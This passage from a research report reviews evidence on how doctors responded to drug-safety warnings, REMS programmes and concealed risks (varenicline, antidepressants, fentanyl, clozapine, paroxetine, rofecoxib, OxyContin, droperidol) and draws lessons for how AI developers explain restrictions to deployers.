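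The MHRA does not seem to have based how it delivered warnings on how dangerous the drugs were. In the first three months of 2009, it had seven other warnings sent directly to healthcare professionals, about drugs that Guthrie and colleagues say caused far less harm. AI developers can make the same mistake, as Anthropic did when it left its fullest account of the biological danger out of its usage policy.

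### A German case that points the other way

Doctors sometimes respond to a danger without any new instruction. In February 2008, doctors in Germany received a letter describing newly discovered side effects of the antibiotic moxifloxacin, including liver failure and life-threatening skin reactions. The letter did not restrict the drug's use. A second letter, in January 2009, limited its use for pneumonia to cases where no other antibiotic was suitable.

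Georgi, Tesch and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of safety warnings for fluoroquinolones on prescribing behaviour*, analysed more than 184,000 prescriptions from Saxony. Moxifloxacin's share of antibiotic prescriptions for pneumonia fell from 29% in 2006 and 2007 to 13% in 2009 and 2010. The researchers dated the change to early 2008, around the time of the first letter, and found no further change after the second.

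The first letter was about new and frightening side effects, while the second mostly added restrictions because of risks that doctors already knew about. This fits what Vansteenkiste and colleagues suspect, that a reason must be new to have much effect. National guidelines already recommended other antibiotics, so doctors who were frightened in 2008 had guidance on what to prescribe instead. But instructions sometimes worked too. When a letter in 2012 restricted levofloxacin, a related antibiotic, a pneumonia patient's chance of receiving it fell by 31%.

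Many doctors had also replaced moxifloxacin with a questionable alternative. After the 2008 moxifloxacin letter, they prescribed levofloxacin to pneumonia patients about 50% more often, and four years later regulators restricted levofloxacin in much the same way. A deployer that knows about a hazard in one model could likewise move its blocked questions to another developer's similar model, which might be just as dangerous and have fewer safeguards.

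### What nobody has compared

Neither the Scottish nor the German study compares warnings that state the risk with warnings that leave it out, which is the comparison that matters most here. To find out what a reason adds, the MHRA would have had to send some doctors the 2004 letter and others a letter that told them to stop using the drugs but did not mention strokes. Regulators rarely have grounds to do that, because a doctor cannot weigh a danger without knowing what it is.

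Nearly half of the patients in Wagner's study missed their first test even though the warning stated the danger. If the FDA had ordered the tests without explaining why, the share might have been much higher or almost the same. So a developer should not expect an explanation alone to secure compliance, but these studies don't show that explanations are useless.

It is also unclear how many doctors had read the warnings. A doctor who never saw the 2009 bulletin was in the same position as one whose regulator had given no reason. Researchers who count prescriptions cannot tell a doctor who knew the reason and rejected it from one who never heard it.

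### New patients and existing patients

In March 2020 the FDA announced a boxed warning for montelukast, an asthma drug, because of reports of depression, aggression and suicidal thoughts. It advised doctors to decide case by case whether to use it for asthma. *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* (Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2026) tracked roughly 600,000 to 750,000 privately insured asthma patients a month from late 2017 to the end of 2022.

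The number of patients starting montelukast dropped by nearly 30% right after the warning and stayed there. Total use fell slowly by roughly 5%, from about 160 to 152 of every 1,000 patients, so most people already taking the drug evidently continued. Some may not have heard of the warning. Others had good reason to continue because they had taken montelukast for years without trouble, often because other treatments had failed.

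The warning coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when people saw their doctors less. But use of other non-inhaled asthma medicines kept growing, so the pandemic probably does not explain the decline. Studies have also reached different conclusions about whether montelukast causes psychiatric problems, so it is hard to say whether a bigger decline would have been better for patients.

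Deployers are likely to show the same inertia. The laboratory-assistant company could easily leave out a risky feature if it were still designing its product. Once universities rely on the feature and nothing has gone wrong, the developer's explanation of the danger is less likely to persuade the company, because its own experience suggests the feature is safe. A developer that expects to restrict something would therefore do better to explain why before deployers build on it.

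### When doctors react too strongly

A stated risk can also put doctors off a drug that their patients need. Varenicline helps people stop smoking. In November 2007 the FDA announced reports of suicidal thoughts and erratic behaviour among people taking it. A public health advisory followed in February 2008 and a boxed warning in July 2009. In 2016 a large trial found no significant increase in psychiatric problems compared with nicotine replacement or a placebo, and the FDA removed the boxed warning that December.

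By then many smokers had gone without the drug. Desai, Good and colleagues (2019), in *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use*, found that the number of patients receiving it each quarter from the US health service for veterans fell by 68.7% in the year after the 2008 advisory, from 32,581 to 10,182. The drug did not yet have a boxed warning. In Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, prescriptions fell by 38.0%.

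The FDA had given everyone the same reason, so the reason probably does not explain the difference between the two programmes. Newspapers had accused the veterans' service of experimenting on traumatised soldiers, and Congress had held a hearing about a "Suicide-Inducing Drug". The service then sent out its own warnings and required doctors to assess a patient's suicide risk before prescribing varenicline. Desai and colleagues could not separate the effects of these measures from those of the FDA's announcements.

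They estimate that 454 veterans may have died because fewer of them stopped smoking, but concede that this is speculative. They assumed that prescribing would otherwise have stayed at its 2008 level, and they took the success and death rates from other groups of patients. The slow recovery in prescribing is better established. At the end of 2018, two years after the FDA removed the warning, the veterans' service was still treating only 18,909 patients a quarter with varenicline.

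In 2007, the FDA could not have known how the trial would turn out, and if the reports had been right, people would have died while it waited. An AI developer that suspects its model has a dangerous ability is in much the same position, and the varenicline case is a reason for it to say how certain it is. If it later withdraws the warning because it was wrong, it should not expect that alone to make deployers restore what they removed.

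### The dispute over antidepressants

Researchers still disagree about whether the FDA's warnings on antidepressants for young people did more harm than good. The FDA based its 2004 boxed warning on 24 short trials with more than 4,400 children and adolescents. Dawson and Pies (2026) report in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* that 4% of those taking an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidality in children and young adults* notes that none of the participants died by suicide.

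The FDA wanted doctors to watch these patients more closely, but many seem to have prescribed less instead. Desai and colleagues cite figures showing that antidepressant prescriptions for children and adolescents fell from 4.1 million in 2002–2003 to 2.8 million in 2006–2007.

Soumerai and colleagues (2024), in *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, found 34 studies of outcomes after the warnings and relied on the 11 with the strongest designs. The only one that measured monitoring found no evidence that it increased. Several found that fewer young people received care for depression. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, a proxy for suicide attempts, then rose markedly, as did suicides. Soumerai considers the pattern too sudden and consistent to be a coincidence. In a statement quoted by Patient Care Online (2024), he recommended that the FDA downgrade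 the boxed warning to a routine one or perhaps remove it.

This argument's weakness is that it relies on trends in whole populations to explain individual deaths. Suicide rates have many causes, and the studies generally cannot show that the young people who died were the ones who had gone without treatment. Dawson and Pies warn against this kind of inference, although they cite Soumerai's review with approval. The finding about monitoring also depends on one study, and HMP Global Learning Network reports that the reviewers urged caution about it.

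Other evidence suggests that the risk described in the warning is real. *Risk and Protective Factors of Self-harm and Suicidality in Adolescents* cites a pooled analysis of trials in which antidepressants raised the odds of suicidal behaviour in young people by about 70%. Soumerai could still be right, because a drug can provoke suicidal behaviour in a few patients while preventing more suicides among the rest. An accurate warning could then increase suicides if it led doctors to leave depression untreated. The two sides mainly disagree about how many young people lost treatment because of the warning, and what happened to them.

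Britain recently moved against Soumerai's recommendation. On 15 October 2026 the MHRA announced that it would add a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour to the patient leaflets for antidepressants. It stressed that its aim was "not to discourage use" and that nobody should stop taking the drugs without consulting a professional. It is also preparing a leaflet, due in 2027, that sets out the benefits beside the risks. These statements and the new leaflet might prevent an over-reaction to the warning, but no one will know for some time.

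For AI restrictions, the comparable loss would be useful work that deployers give up. If the laboratory-assistant company read only that its model could help somebody start an epidemic, it might drop all virology work, including vaccine research. That would be less likely if the developer also explained which work should continue.

### Why deployers may behave differently

Doctors have stronger reasons than deployers to take a stated risk seriously, because a side effect harms the doctor's own patient, who might sue, while the misuse of a model may harm only strangers. But the FDA does not normally punish a doctor who ignores a boxed warning, whereas a developer can cut off a deployer's access. It is hard to say which difference matters more, so compliance rates among doctors do not predict how often deployers would comply.

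Most doctors also earn nothing extra by prescribing one drug instead of another, while a deployer may lose customers by following a restriction. Anaemia drugs are a rare case where money was involved. In March 2007 the FDA added a boxed warning to them, and their use in cancer patients fell sharply. *Influence of safety warnings on ESA prescribing among dialysis patients* found no similarly sharp fall in kidney clinics, which until 2011 could bill separately for each dose. But cancer doctors, unlike kidney clinics, also had to discuss the risks with each patient and obtain a signature, so the money may explain only part of the difference.

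## Do compulsory drug-safety programmes work better than warnings?

There is little evidence that compulsory programmes do much more than a good warning. After the FDA required doctors to enrol before prescribing fast-acting fentanyl, doctors gave it less often to the patients it was most likely to kill, but total prescribing fell only briefly. A programme for anaemia drugs added little to what earlier warnings and payment rules had achieved. These programmes both explain a danger and enforce precautions against it, so even when one works, it is hard to tell whether the explanation or the enforcement was responsible.

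### How a REMS works

In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to require a manufacturer to run a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) when the FDA thinks a boxed warning is not enough. The FDA names the risk and sets a goal, such as preventing overdoses, and the manufacturer has to take measures to meet it. Some drugs need only a leaflet for patients, but for the most dangerous ones the FDA can require doctors to train and pass a test, pharmacies to obtain certification, or patients to enrol or have regular laboratory tests.

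The programme for fast-acting fentanyl uses most of these measures. The drug is a powerful opioid that patients absorb through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA approved it only for sudden bursts of pain in cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock. Their bodies have become tolerant, whereas the same dose could stop another person's breathing. Pergolizzi, Gharibo and colleagues (2013), in *Development of Federally Mandated Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)*, describe the programme, which began in March 2012:

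1. The doctor reads training material, passes a knowledge test and signs an enrolment form. Every two years the doctor has to do this again.
2. The doctor explains the risks to the patient, and both sign an agreement. They have ten working days from the first prescription to send it in.
3. The pharmacy enrols and trains its staff. Distributors may supply only enrolled pharmacies.
4. Before handing over the drug, the pharmacist uses a computer system to confirm that the doctor, the patient and the pharmacy are all enrolled.

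The training and the agreement gave people the reason for the rules, and the pharmacist's check enforced enrolment. But Pergolizzi and colleagues describe no automatic check on whether the patient had cancer or was used to opioids, so the programme still relied on the doctor's judgement for the two points that matter most for safety.

### What happened to fentanyl prescribing

In *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl*, Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019) used an interrupted time series to study 99,601 prescriptions filled between 2010 and 2014. The patients had drug cover through Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people.

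| | Before the programme | Immediate change | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions per 100,000 members | Falling 1.0% a month | Down 26.7% | Rising 2.0% a month |
| Share of first prescriptions going to patients without known tolerance | About 30%, with no clear trend | Down by 22.5% of its previous level | Falling 2.0% a month |
| Share of prescriptions going to patients without cancer | Falling 0.3% a month | No significant change | No significant change in trend |

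Opioid prescribing as a whole did not drop in March 2012, so the programme probably caused the sudden fall in fentanyl prescriptions. But about a year later fentanyl prescriptions began to rise, and they returned almost to their old level. The number of doctors prescribing the drug stayed low, so each was writing more prescriptions on average.

The recovery coincided with the rise of Subsys, a fentanyl spray. Fleischman and colleagues cite reports that its manufacturer used aggressive and possibly illegal sales methods, and that it helped doctors and patients through the programme's requirements. Enrolment probably put off doctors who seldom needed the drug. It did much less to stop those who wanted to prescribe a lot of it, especially once the manufacturer was helping them meet the requirements.

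Prescriptions initially fell by about 27% both for patients with cancer, for whom the drug was intended, and for patients without it. When the researchers counted a cancer diagnosis from any year of the study, the share of prescriptions going to patients without cancer did fall by 7.2% at first, but it then began to rise.

Doctors therefore became more careful about tolerance but not, in the main analysis, about cancer. If the pharmacist's check covered neither, enforcement is unlikely to explain the difference, but the reasons for the two limits might. A doctor who gives the drug to someone without tolerance risks killing that patient with the first dose. Breaking the cancer limit carries no such obvious danger, because a patient who has taken strong opioids for years for back pain may tolerate the dose as well as a cancer patient would. If doctors thought this way, explaining the danger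 of a fatal overdose affected their prescribing more than the enrolment rules did.

This is conjecture, since nobody asked the doctors, and convenience could explain the result equally well. A doctor could satisfy the tolerance rule by waiting until a patient had taken a set daily dose of another opioid for a week, but could satisfy the cancer rule only by refusing the drug to patients without cancer. Those patients received 72% of the prescriptions, so refusing them all would have ended most of the drug's use.

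The figures on tolerance might also overstate inappropriate prescribing, because insurance data miss prescriptions that patients pay for in cash. Jeffery, Chaisson and colleagues (2020) tested this with medical records in *Assessment of Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing of Opioid Analgesics Requiring Prior Opioid Tolerance*. In insurance data from 2007 to 2016, 36% of 2,440 new courses of fast-acting fentanyl showed no evidence of tolerance. The researchers then checked medical records for a wider group of opioids that are safe only for tolerant patients, and found the missing evidence in just 0.5% of 20,044 cases.

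The records were patchy, which weakens that check. They showed tolerance in only 3% of cases, compared with 46% in the insurance data. But in 939 cases where the two sources matched more closely, the records still added only 4%, so missing data probably don't explain most of the apparent lapses.

Jeffery and colleagues also found that doctors' prescribing had improved. The share of fast-acting fentanyl patients with evidence of tolerance was 18 percentage points higher in 2016 than in 2007. It rose by 12 points for high-dose oxycodone and 3.5 points for fentanyl patches, which the fast-acting fentanyl programme did not cover. The 18-point estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 8 to 29 points. The rise for oxycodone suggests that some of the improvement would have happened without the programme.

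### Adding a programme to an existing warning

Anaemia drugs received a boxed warning in 2007 and a REMS three years later, so it is easier to see what the programme added than it is with fentanyl, where doctors received the training and the enrolment rules together.

These drugs help the body make red blood cells, so that people having chemotherapy need fewer transfusions. Trials found that they could also speed up tumour growth and shorten patients' lives. The REMS required doctors and hospitals to be certified, and it required a signed form about the risks for each cancer patient.

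The FDA later examined data from outpatient cancer clinics for 2006 to 2014. By the time the programme was fully running in 2011, fewer patients were already getting the drugs, and doctors were more often waiting until the anaemia was severe enough to treat and starting at the right dose. According to the FDA's *Information on Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents (ESA)*, the programme had "minimal impact" beyond these earlier changes. The agency ended it in 2017.

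The warning does not deserve all the credit, because Medicare also restricted payment for the drugs in 2007 to cancer patients with more severe anaemia. A clinic that expected no payment had a good reason to stop using them, whether or not its doctors believed the warning.

The US health service for veterans offers a partial check, because its doctors earn a salary and do not profit from the drugs they give. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents*, followed its cancer patients from 2005 to 2012. Among those with anaemia from chemotherapy, the share receiving one of the two drugs fell from 22% to 1%, and the share receiving the other from 11% to 1%. Use was already falling before the boxed warning and dropped more sharply around the time it was issued. Hoque and colleagues link the early decline to two large trials published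 in 2003. If they are right, many doctors responded to the trial evidence years before the FDA's warning. In Ontario, Canada, however, use began to fall only after the 2007 warnings.

The veterans' doctors had already cut most of their use of the drugs by the time the REMS began, but they then became more sparing. Before the programme, red cells made up an average of 30% of patients' blood when treatment started, compared with 21% afterwards. The researchers suggest that the consent process made patients and doctors more reluctant to use the drugs early. If so, the effect came from explaining the risks, including to patients, whom the form brought into a decision that doctors might otherwise have made alone. But the few veterans who still received the drugs after the programme began may simply have been sicker. The study also found no fall in blood clots or deaths, though so few people were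 taking the drugs by then that a benefit would have been hard to detect.

### Clozapine after the programme ended

In 2025 the FDA did the reverse with clozapine, dropping the programme and keeping the warning. Clozapine is the only drug it has approved for schizophrenia that other medicines have failed to control, but it can cause severe neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. Eight patients died soon after the drug's launch in Finland in the 1970s (Sarpatwari et al., 2025, *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing*). To win US approval in 1989, the manufacturer had to set up weekly blood testing, and in 2015 a single REMS replaced the different manufacturers' separate programmes.

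The fentanyl programme required prescribers to prove only that everyone had enrolled, but the clozapine programme was designed to check the precaution itself. Patients had to have a blood test every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and monthly after that. The doctor had to enter each result on a form to prove that the patient's blood was safe, and the pharmacist could supply more clozapine only once the system had authorised it.

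In practice the FDA never fully enforced these rules. The website had technical faults and callers waited a long time for help. Because patients who suddenly stop taking clozapine can become seriously ill, the agency let pharmacists supply the drug without completing every check. The FDA (2024) reported in a correction to its figures that 64,208 patients had obtained clozapine through two kinds of exception.

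The FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024), a briefing for its outside advisers, reports a survey of 196 doctors who had prescribed clozapine. Almost 60% agreed that the programme's requirements had delayed treatment, but 77% considered blood tests necessary, and about two-thirds thought the advantages of the testing rules outweighed the disadvantages. The FDA estimates that only 12% to 18% of the Americans who might need clozapine receive it. The programme was one of several reasons, which also included the drug's other side effects and doctors' lack of experience with it.

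Doctors knew about the risk of neutropenia but did not always test for it. In the programme's 2024 survey, they answered 93% of the questions about it correctly. New patients should have about four blood tests a month, but two studies of insurance claims found medians of 2.1 and 3.1. About 37% of patients had no recorded test in the month before they started treatment. After the first six months, when the schedule is less demanding, testing matched the recommendations. The surveyed doctors may not be the ones who skipped tests, and claims data can miss some tests.

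Doctors who sent in the programme's forms did much better, with more than 90% of their patients tested on schedule. This is weak evidence for the programme, because doctors who complete the forms may be the ones who would have tested anyway. The claims data did not show which doctors were taking part, so the FDA could not compare them with the rest. The agency concluded that it did not know how the REMS affected monitoring.

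In November 2024 the FDA's advisers voted that the programme's documentation rules and compulsory education were unnecessary for safe use, by 14 to 1 in each case. According to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024), most expected doctors to continue testing without being forced. Others thought some tests would lapse, but that this was better than leaving people without treatment. Several worried that the programme's focus on neutropenia distracted doctors from clozapine's other dangers, such as constipation and inflammation of the heart. Psychiatric News' *FDA Panel Votes 14-1 Against Clozapine* (2024) reports that one adviser, the epidemiologist Sascha Dublin, hoped for better ways to support monitoring without "a punitive and technocratic approach".

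The FDA stopped expecting people to take part in February 2025 and formally ended the programme on 13 June. It expected the change to improve access and judged the drug's labelling sufficient to manage the risk (FDA, 2025). The boxed warning remains, and the agency still recommends the same schedule of blood tests. Doctors therefore have the same instruction and reason as before, but pharmacists no longer have to see a test result.

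More patients may now be getting clozapine. *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) found that the rate of new prescriptions rose from about 12 to 26 per 10,000 patients a month between March 2025 and April 2026. There was no sudden jump, which fits the idea that doctors change their habits slowly. However, the number of patients in the database shrank over the same period, and the average number of new prescriptions fell from 154 to 140 a month. The study also had no comparison group, so the true increase could be much smaller.

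Preusch and colleagues did not count blood tests, and no figures on testing since the change seem to have appeared yet. Such figures would be very useful, but even a steady rate of testing would be hard to interpret. The FDA had enforced the rules only loosely for nine years, and psychiatrists, who had been ordering these tests for more than three decades, might continue out of habit. A deployer facing a new restriction would not have that habit.

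### Separating explanation from enforcement

An ideal test of enforcement would give two groups of doctors the same explanation and check up on only one of them. The history of isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, comes fairly close to this test. Until 2006, US doctors put a sticker on each prescription to show that they had followed the safety rules, including pregnancy testing. The iPLEDGE programme then replaced the stickers with a central system, which a pharmacist must consult before supplying the drug. Patients who could become pregnant have to record regular negative tests. Doctors and patients had heard about the same danger under both programmes.

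Shin and colleagues compared the two programmes in 2011, using records from a large Californian health system, and found no significant fall in the rate of pregnancies during treatment. Such pregnancies were rare under either programme, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. It also can't show that enforcement is useless, because the sticker system was a mild form of enforcement. But the result suggests that once people know about a serious danger, tighter checks may add less than their designers hope, partly because a patient can pass a monthly test and become pregnant before the next one.

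Every REMS states the risk it is meant to reduce, so no one has compared an enforced rule with and without its reason, and no one has done this for warnings either. These programmes therefore can't show how much compliance a developer would lose by enforcing a restriction without explaining it.

They are more useful on the narrower question of what an explanation can and cannot do once a rule is enforced. Fentanyl prescribers had passed a test on the drug's proper use, yet they continued to give most of it to people without cancer. Clozapine prescribers knew why blood tests mattered but still skipped many of them when the schedule was most demanding. In both cases, the rule doctors followed least was the one that caused them or their patients the most trouble.

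### Which AI arrangements resemble a REMS?

Vetted access to AI models is the nearest equivalent to these programmes, because the customer has to apply and make promises, much as a pharmacy does. The fentanyl programme suggests two ways this could go wrong. Some respectable laboratories might decide that applying isn't worth the trouble, while a customer with a strong commercial motive would get approved and then use the model heavily.

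A developer could also make access depend on taking the precaution instead of on enrolling. OpenAI, for example, could refuse every request that lacked the anonymous user identifier it now only recommends, as a pharmacist was supposed to refuse clozapine without a blood result. The laboratory-assistant company could still give all its scientists the same identifier, but it would be less likely to do so if it understood what the identifiers were for.

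AI restrictions differ from drug-safety programmes in several ways. A blood result comes from a laboratory, and a doctor would have to falsify it to cheat. No similar test measures how carefully a company watches its customers, so the developer would mostly be relying on the company's own account. The developer does have one advantage over the FDA, which is that it controls access directly instead of depending on thousands of pharmacists.

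Patients also want the precautions to work, whereas a scientist planning to make a weapon would sign any agreement. The fentanyl programme also did little about people who never saw the prescriber. Pergolizzi and colleagues cite a survey in which 71% of people who misused prescription opioids had got them from a friend or relative. Similarly, if staff at a vetted laboratory shared a password, people who had not been vetted could gain access.

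Finally, the FDA does not sell the drugs it restricts, and the law requires it to check that a REMS does not unduly limit access or burden the health system. That is partly why clozapine patients and their families could argue against the programme at a public hearing and see it end seven months later. A deployer that thinks an AI developer's restriction does more harm than good has to complain to the developer, which may also be a competitor.

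## What happens when a drug's risk is left off the label?

Doctors keep prescribing the drug, sometimes in very large numbers, and many stop once they learn of the danger. The makers of the antidepressant paroxetine, the painkiller rofecoxib and the opioid OxyContin all had evidence of a risk that their labels left out or played down. These cases support explaining AI restrictions only indirectly, because a doctor who hears nothing about a danger has no restriction to follow, while a deployer may know about a restriction and lack only the reason. Droperidol, a drug for nausea and agitation, is a closer match, because doctors knew both the restriction and the official reason for it, and many did not believe the reason.

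### Paroxetine and "emotional lability"

In the 1990s the company that is now GlaxoSmithKline ran Study 329, a trial of paroxetine (Paxil) in 275 depressed adolescents. A 2001 article concluded that the drug was safe and effective for them. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues re-examined the company's records in *Restoring Study 329* (2015) and concluded that the drug was neither. On a 52-point depression scale, patients on paroxetine improved by 10.7 points and patients on a placebo by 9.1. The difference was not statistically significant and was well below the four points that the trial's designers had considered meaningful.

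The number of patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour depends on who counted.

| Source of the count | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Placebo (87 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 1 |
| Company's internal report | 7 | 1 |
| 2015 re-analysis | 11 | 2 |

The re-analysis found more cases partly because it included the weeks when patients were coming off the drug. Le Noury and colleagues concede that other reasonable decisions would produce other totals. They also disclose that two of them had ties to people suing drug companies. One was an expert witness for plaintiffs in paroxetine cases, and a law firm had paid the other to analyse documents about Study 329.

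The wording probably misled doctors more than the count did. The article and the internal report mostly described these events as "emotional lability", a category that also covered mood swings and crying, so a doctor reading it might well have pictured a tearful teenager rather than an overdose.

GSK had run two other trials in depressed young people, and neither showed that paroxetine worked. In one of them, patients on placebo did better on the main measure. According to the New York Attorney General's *Complaint* (2004), a 1998 internal document gave the company's target as "to effectively manage the dissemination of these data". GSK published Study 329 in full but not the other two. Doctors who wrote to ask about adolescents received letters that left out the least favourable trial. One letter gave figures for emotional lability, but only for patients on paroxetine, so doctors could not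 see that the placebo group had fared better.

GSK called New York's accusations "unfounded" and paid $2.5 million to settle, according to American Medical News' *Drug firm settles New York lawsuit over Paxil data* (2004). The Los Angeles Times' *Glaxo to Disclose All Drug Studies* reports that it also agreed to put summaries of its trials online. In 2012 it agreed to plead guilty to a narrower charge, that Paxil's labelling was false and misleading about patients under 18. The $3 billion payment covered several drugs, and the claims beyond the guilty pleas remained allegations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*.

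The New York Attorney General estimated that American doctors wrote about 2.1 million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents in 2002. On 10 June 2003, the MHRA announced that depressed young people on paroxetine were 1.5 to 3.2 times as likely as those on a placebo to harm themselves or show possible suicidal behaviour. Nine days later, the FDA advised against using the drug for these patients.

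Doctors responded quickly to the FDA's statement. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* examined insurance claims for 22,689 new episodes of depression in American children. Among the children who received an antidepressant, the share on paroxetine fell from 20% to 8% in the four months after the statement. The study had no comparison group, but a separate analysis of pharmacy data showed a drop at the same time. Young people's use of paroxetine had been growing until June 2003 and then fell sharply, according to Psychiatric News' *Pharmacy Data Shed More Light on Antidepressant Trends*.

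### Rofecoxib and heart attacks

Merck began selling rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999. In June 2000 the FDA received the results of a trial in which 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of patients on an older painkiller, naproxen. As *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* recounts, the early explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. Rofecoxib's label did not warn about heart attacks and strokes until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial compared it with a placebo and found the same danger, a result that naproxen could not explain.

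Merck may have sincerely believed the naproxen theory, and if it had been right, doctors would have needed no warning. But in April 2001, Merck's own analysis of two trials in Alzheimer's patients showed significantly more deaths among those taking rofecoxib. The published articles on those trials described the drug as "well tolerated". According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, researchers who later studied Merck's internal documents found that the company had neither told the FDA about this analysis nor published it promptly.

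More than 80 million people took rofecoxib. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the drug could have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes. That figure is probably too high, because it applies the risk from a long trial to everyone who took the drug. In the researchers' own data, people who had taken it continuously for less than three months had no clear increase in risk.

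*Changes in the characteristics of patients* found that the number of people in Britain taking rofecoxib and similar painkillers rose until rofecoxib was withdrawn, then dropped sharply. Some of that drop occurred simply because nobody could prescribe rofecoxib any more.

### OxyContin's reassuring label

Purdue Pharma's OxyContin is a tablet that releases the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours. The label the FDA approved in 1995 described the risk of misuse and addiction as low. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* finds that there was no evidence for this claim, and blames the FDA as well as the company.

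OxyContin releases its oxycodone slowly only if the patient swallows the tablet whole. By the time the drug went on sale in 1996, people in the field already knew that crushing a tablet freed about two-thirds of its oxycodone, according to *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective*. Purdue still promoted it heavily, especially for pain unrelated to cancer. In 2007 an affiliated company paid $470 million in fines over claims that OxyContin was not addictive, and three executives pleaded guilty to misbranding it. *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis* cites recent work that gives OxyContin's launch and marketing a leading role in the growth of overdose deaths.

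OxyContin's label was worse than one that left out addiction entirely, because it gave doctors a reason to worry less about it. If the label hadn't mentioned addiction, they might have stayed cautious out of habit because the drug was a strong opioid.

### Hidden risks and unexplained restrictions

These companies failed mainly by hiding or denying a risk, which left doctors with little or no restriction to follow. An AI developer would do the same if it knew that its model often invented drug doses and sold the model to hospitals without telling them. The drug cases are strong evidence against hiding known risks, but they cannot show how much less carefully people follow a restriction when they do not know the reason for it.

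The companies also had different motives from most AI developers that restrict their models. GSK could sell more paroxetine to young people by keeping quiet about the danger, while a developer that blocks virology questions usually gives up some sales. A deployer might still suspect the developer of protecting its own products, but has less reason to suspect it of hiding a danger to make money.

Paroxetine is a partial exception because the FDA had never approved it for anyone under 18, which gave doctors a limit of sorts. But doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for other uses, and a missing approval can mean only that nobody has finished the trials. Trials of paroxetine in minors had been done and had gone badly. In June 2003 the FDA left the drug's approval unchanged but explained the reason for caution, and paroxetine's share fell by more than half.

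Of these cases, this one probably comes closest to a comparison of a restriction before and after its reason became known. The comparison is imperfect because the FDA also explicitly told doctors not to use the drug for depressed children, and the news was alarming enough to reach parents. A deployer faces a similar puzzle when a developer's terms rule out medical use, because the deployer can't tell whether the developer never tested the model on medical questions or tested it and found it dangerous.

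In September 2025, the journal that published Study 329 attached an "expression of concern" to the article, a warning to treat it with caution, but gave no reason except that people had raised concerns. Peter Doshi, an editor at The BMJ, called the notice "devoid of detail" in Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A doctor who saw only the notice could not tell whether to doubt the article's account of the drug's benefits, its harms, or both. The journal had not finished its review by the following spring, when a judge dismissed a lawsuit seeking a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

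Some American states made doctors write prescriptions for strong opioids, including OxyContin, on special triplicate forms. Surveys by Purdue, OxyContin's maker, suggested that the forms put doctors off because they disliked the paperwork and worried about government oversight. Burdensome rules can evidently reduce prescribing even when a drug's label is falsely reassuring, as OxyContin's was.

The other restraint was a new tablet that is harder to crush, which replaced the original OxyContin in August 2010. *Purdue’s development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, a 2026 study of the company's documents, traces the tablet's development to commercial pressure. *Protocol: changes in rates of opioid overdose and poisoning events* summarises early evidence that abuse of the drug fell before levelling off. A safety measure can therefore work even if the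 company had another motive for it. But a hard tablet resists crushing whatever anyone thinks of Purdue, much as a classifier blocks a question whatever the deployer thinks of the developer. A rule that depends on the deployer's cooperation can fail if the deployer distrusts the developer's motives.

### Droperidol and a reason that doctors doubted

In December 2001 the FDA added a boxed warning to droperidol that the drug could disturb the heart's rhythm, sometimes fatally. The agency recommended an electrocardiogram (ECG) before each dose and two to three hours of monitoring afterwards. Hospitals used droperidol for nausea after surgery, and emergency doctors also relied on it to treat headaches and to calm violent or drunk patients. Sales fell by 90% within a year of the warning.

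Many doctors thought the evidence behind the droperidol warning was poor. Researchers used freedom of information requests to obtain the roughly 270 reports of harm on which it was based. *The Incidence of QT Prolongation and Torsades des Pointes* (Cole, Lee and colleagues, 2020) summarises what they found. Some reports were duplicates, including one cardiac arrest that appeared five times. A single company had filed 71 of the reports on one day in July 2001, a few months after it stopped selling droperidol in Europe, and these included 53 of the 94 deaths. The events in that batch were, on average, more than seven years old. Many of the patients who died abroad had received at least 50 mg, while emergency doctors typically gave 2.5 to 5 mg.

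Cole and colleagues, whose hospital used droperidol routinely, think the warning is overstated. Among 16,546 patients who received the drug there between 1997 and 2001, they found one case of the dangerous rhythm. DiSalvo, Backus and Chiang (2021), in *Comment on “The Incidence of QT Prolongation and Torsades des Pointes”*, object that this search could have missed cases, because only about one in six of the patients who were not critically ill had an ECG. That objection applies less to an Australian study that Cole and colleagues cite, in which 1,009 of 1,403 patients had an ECG within two hours. The patients in that study received higher doses, and none died or developed a dangerous rhythm.

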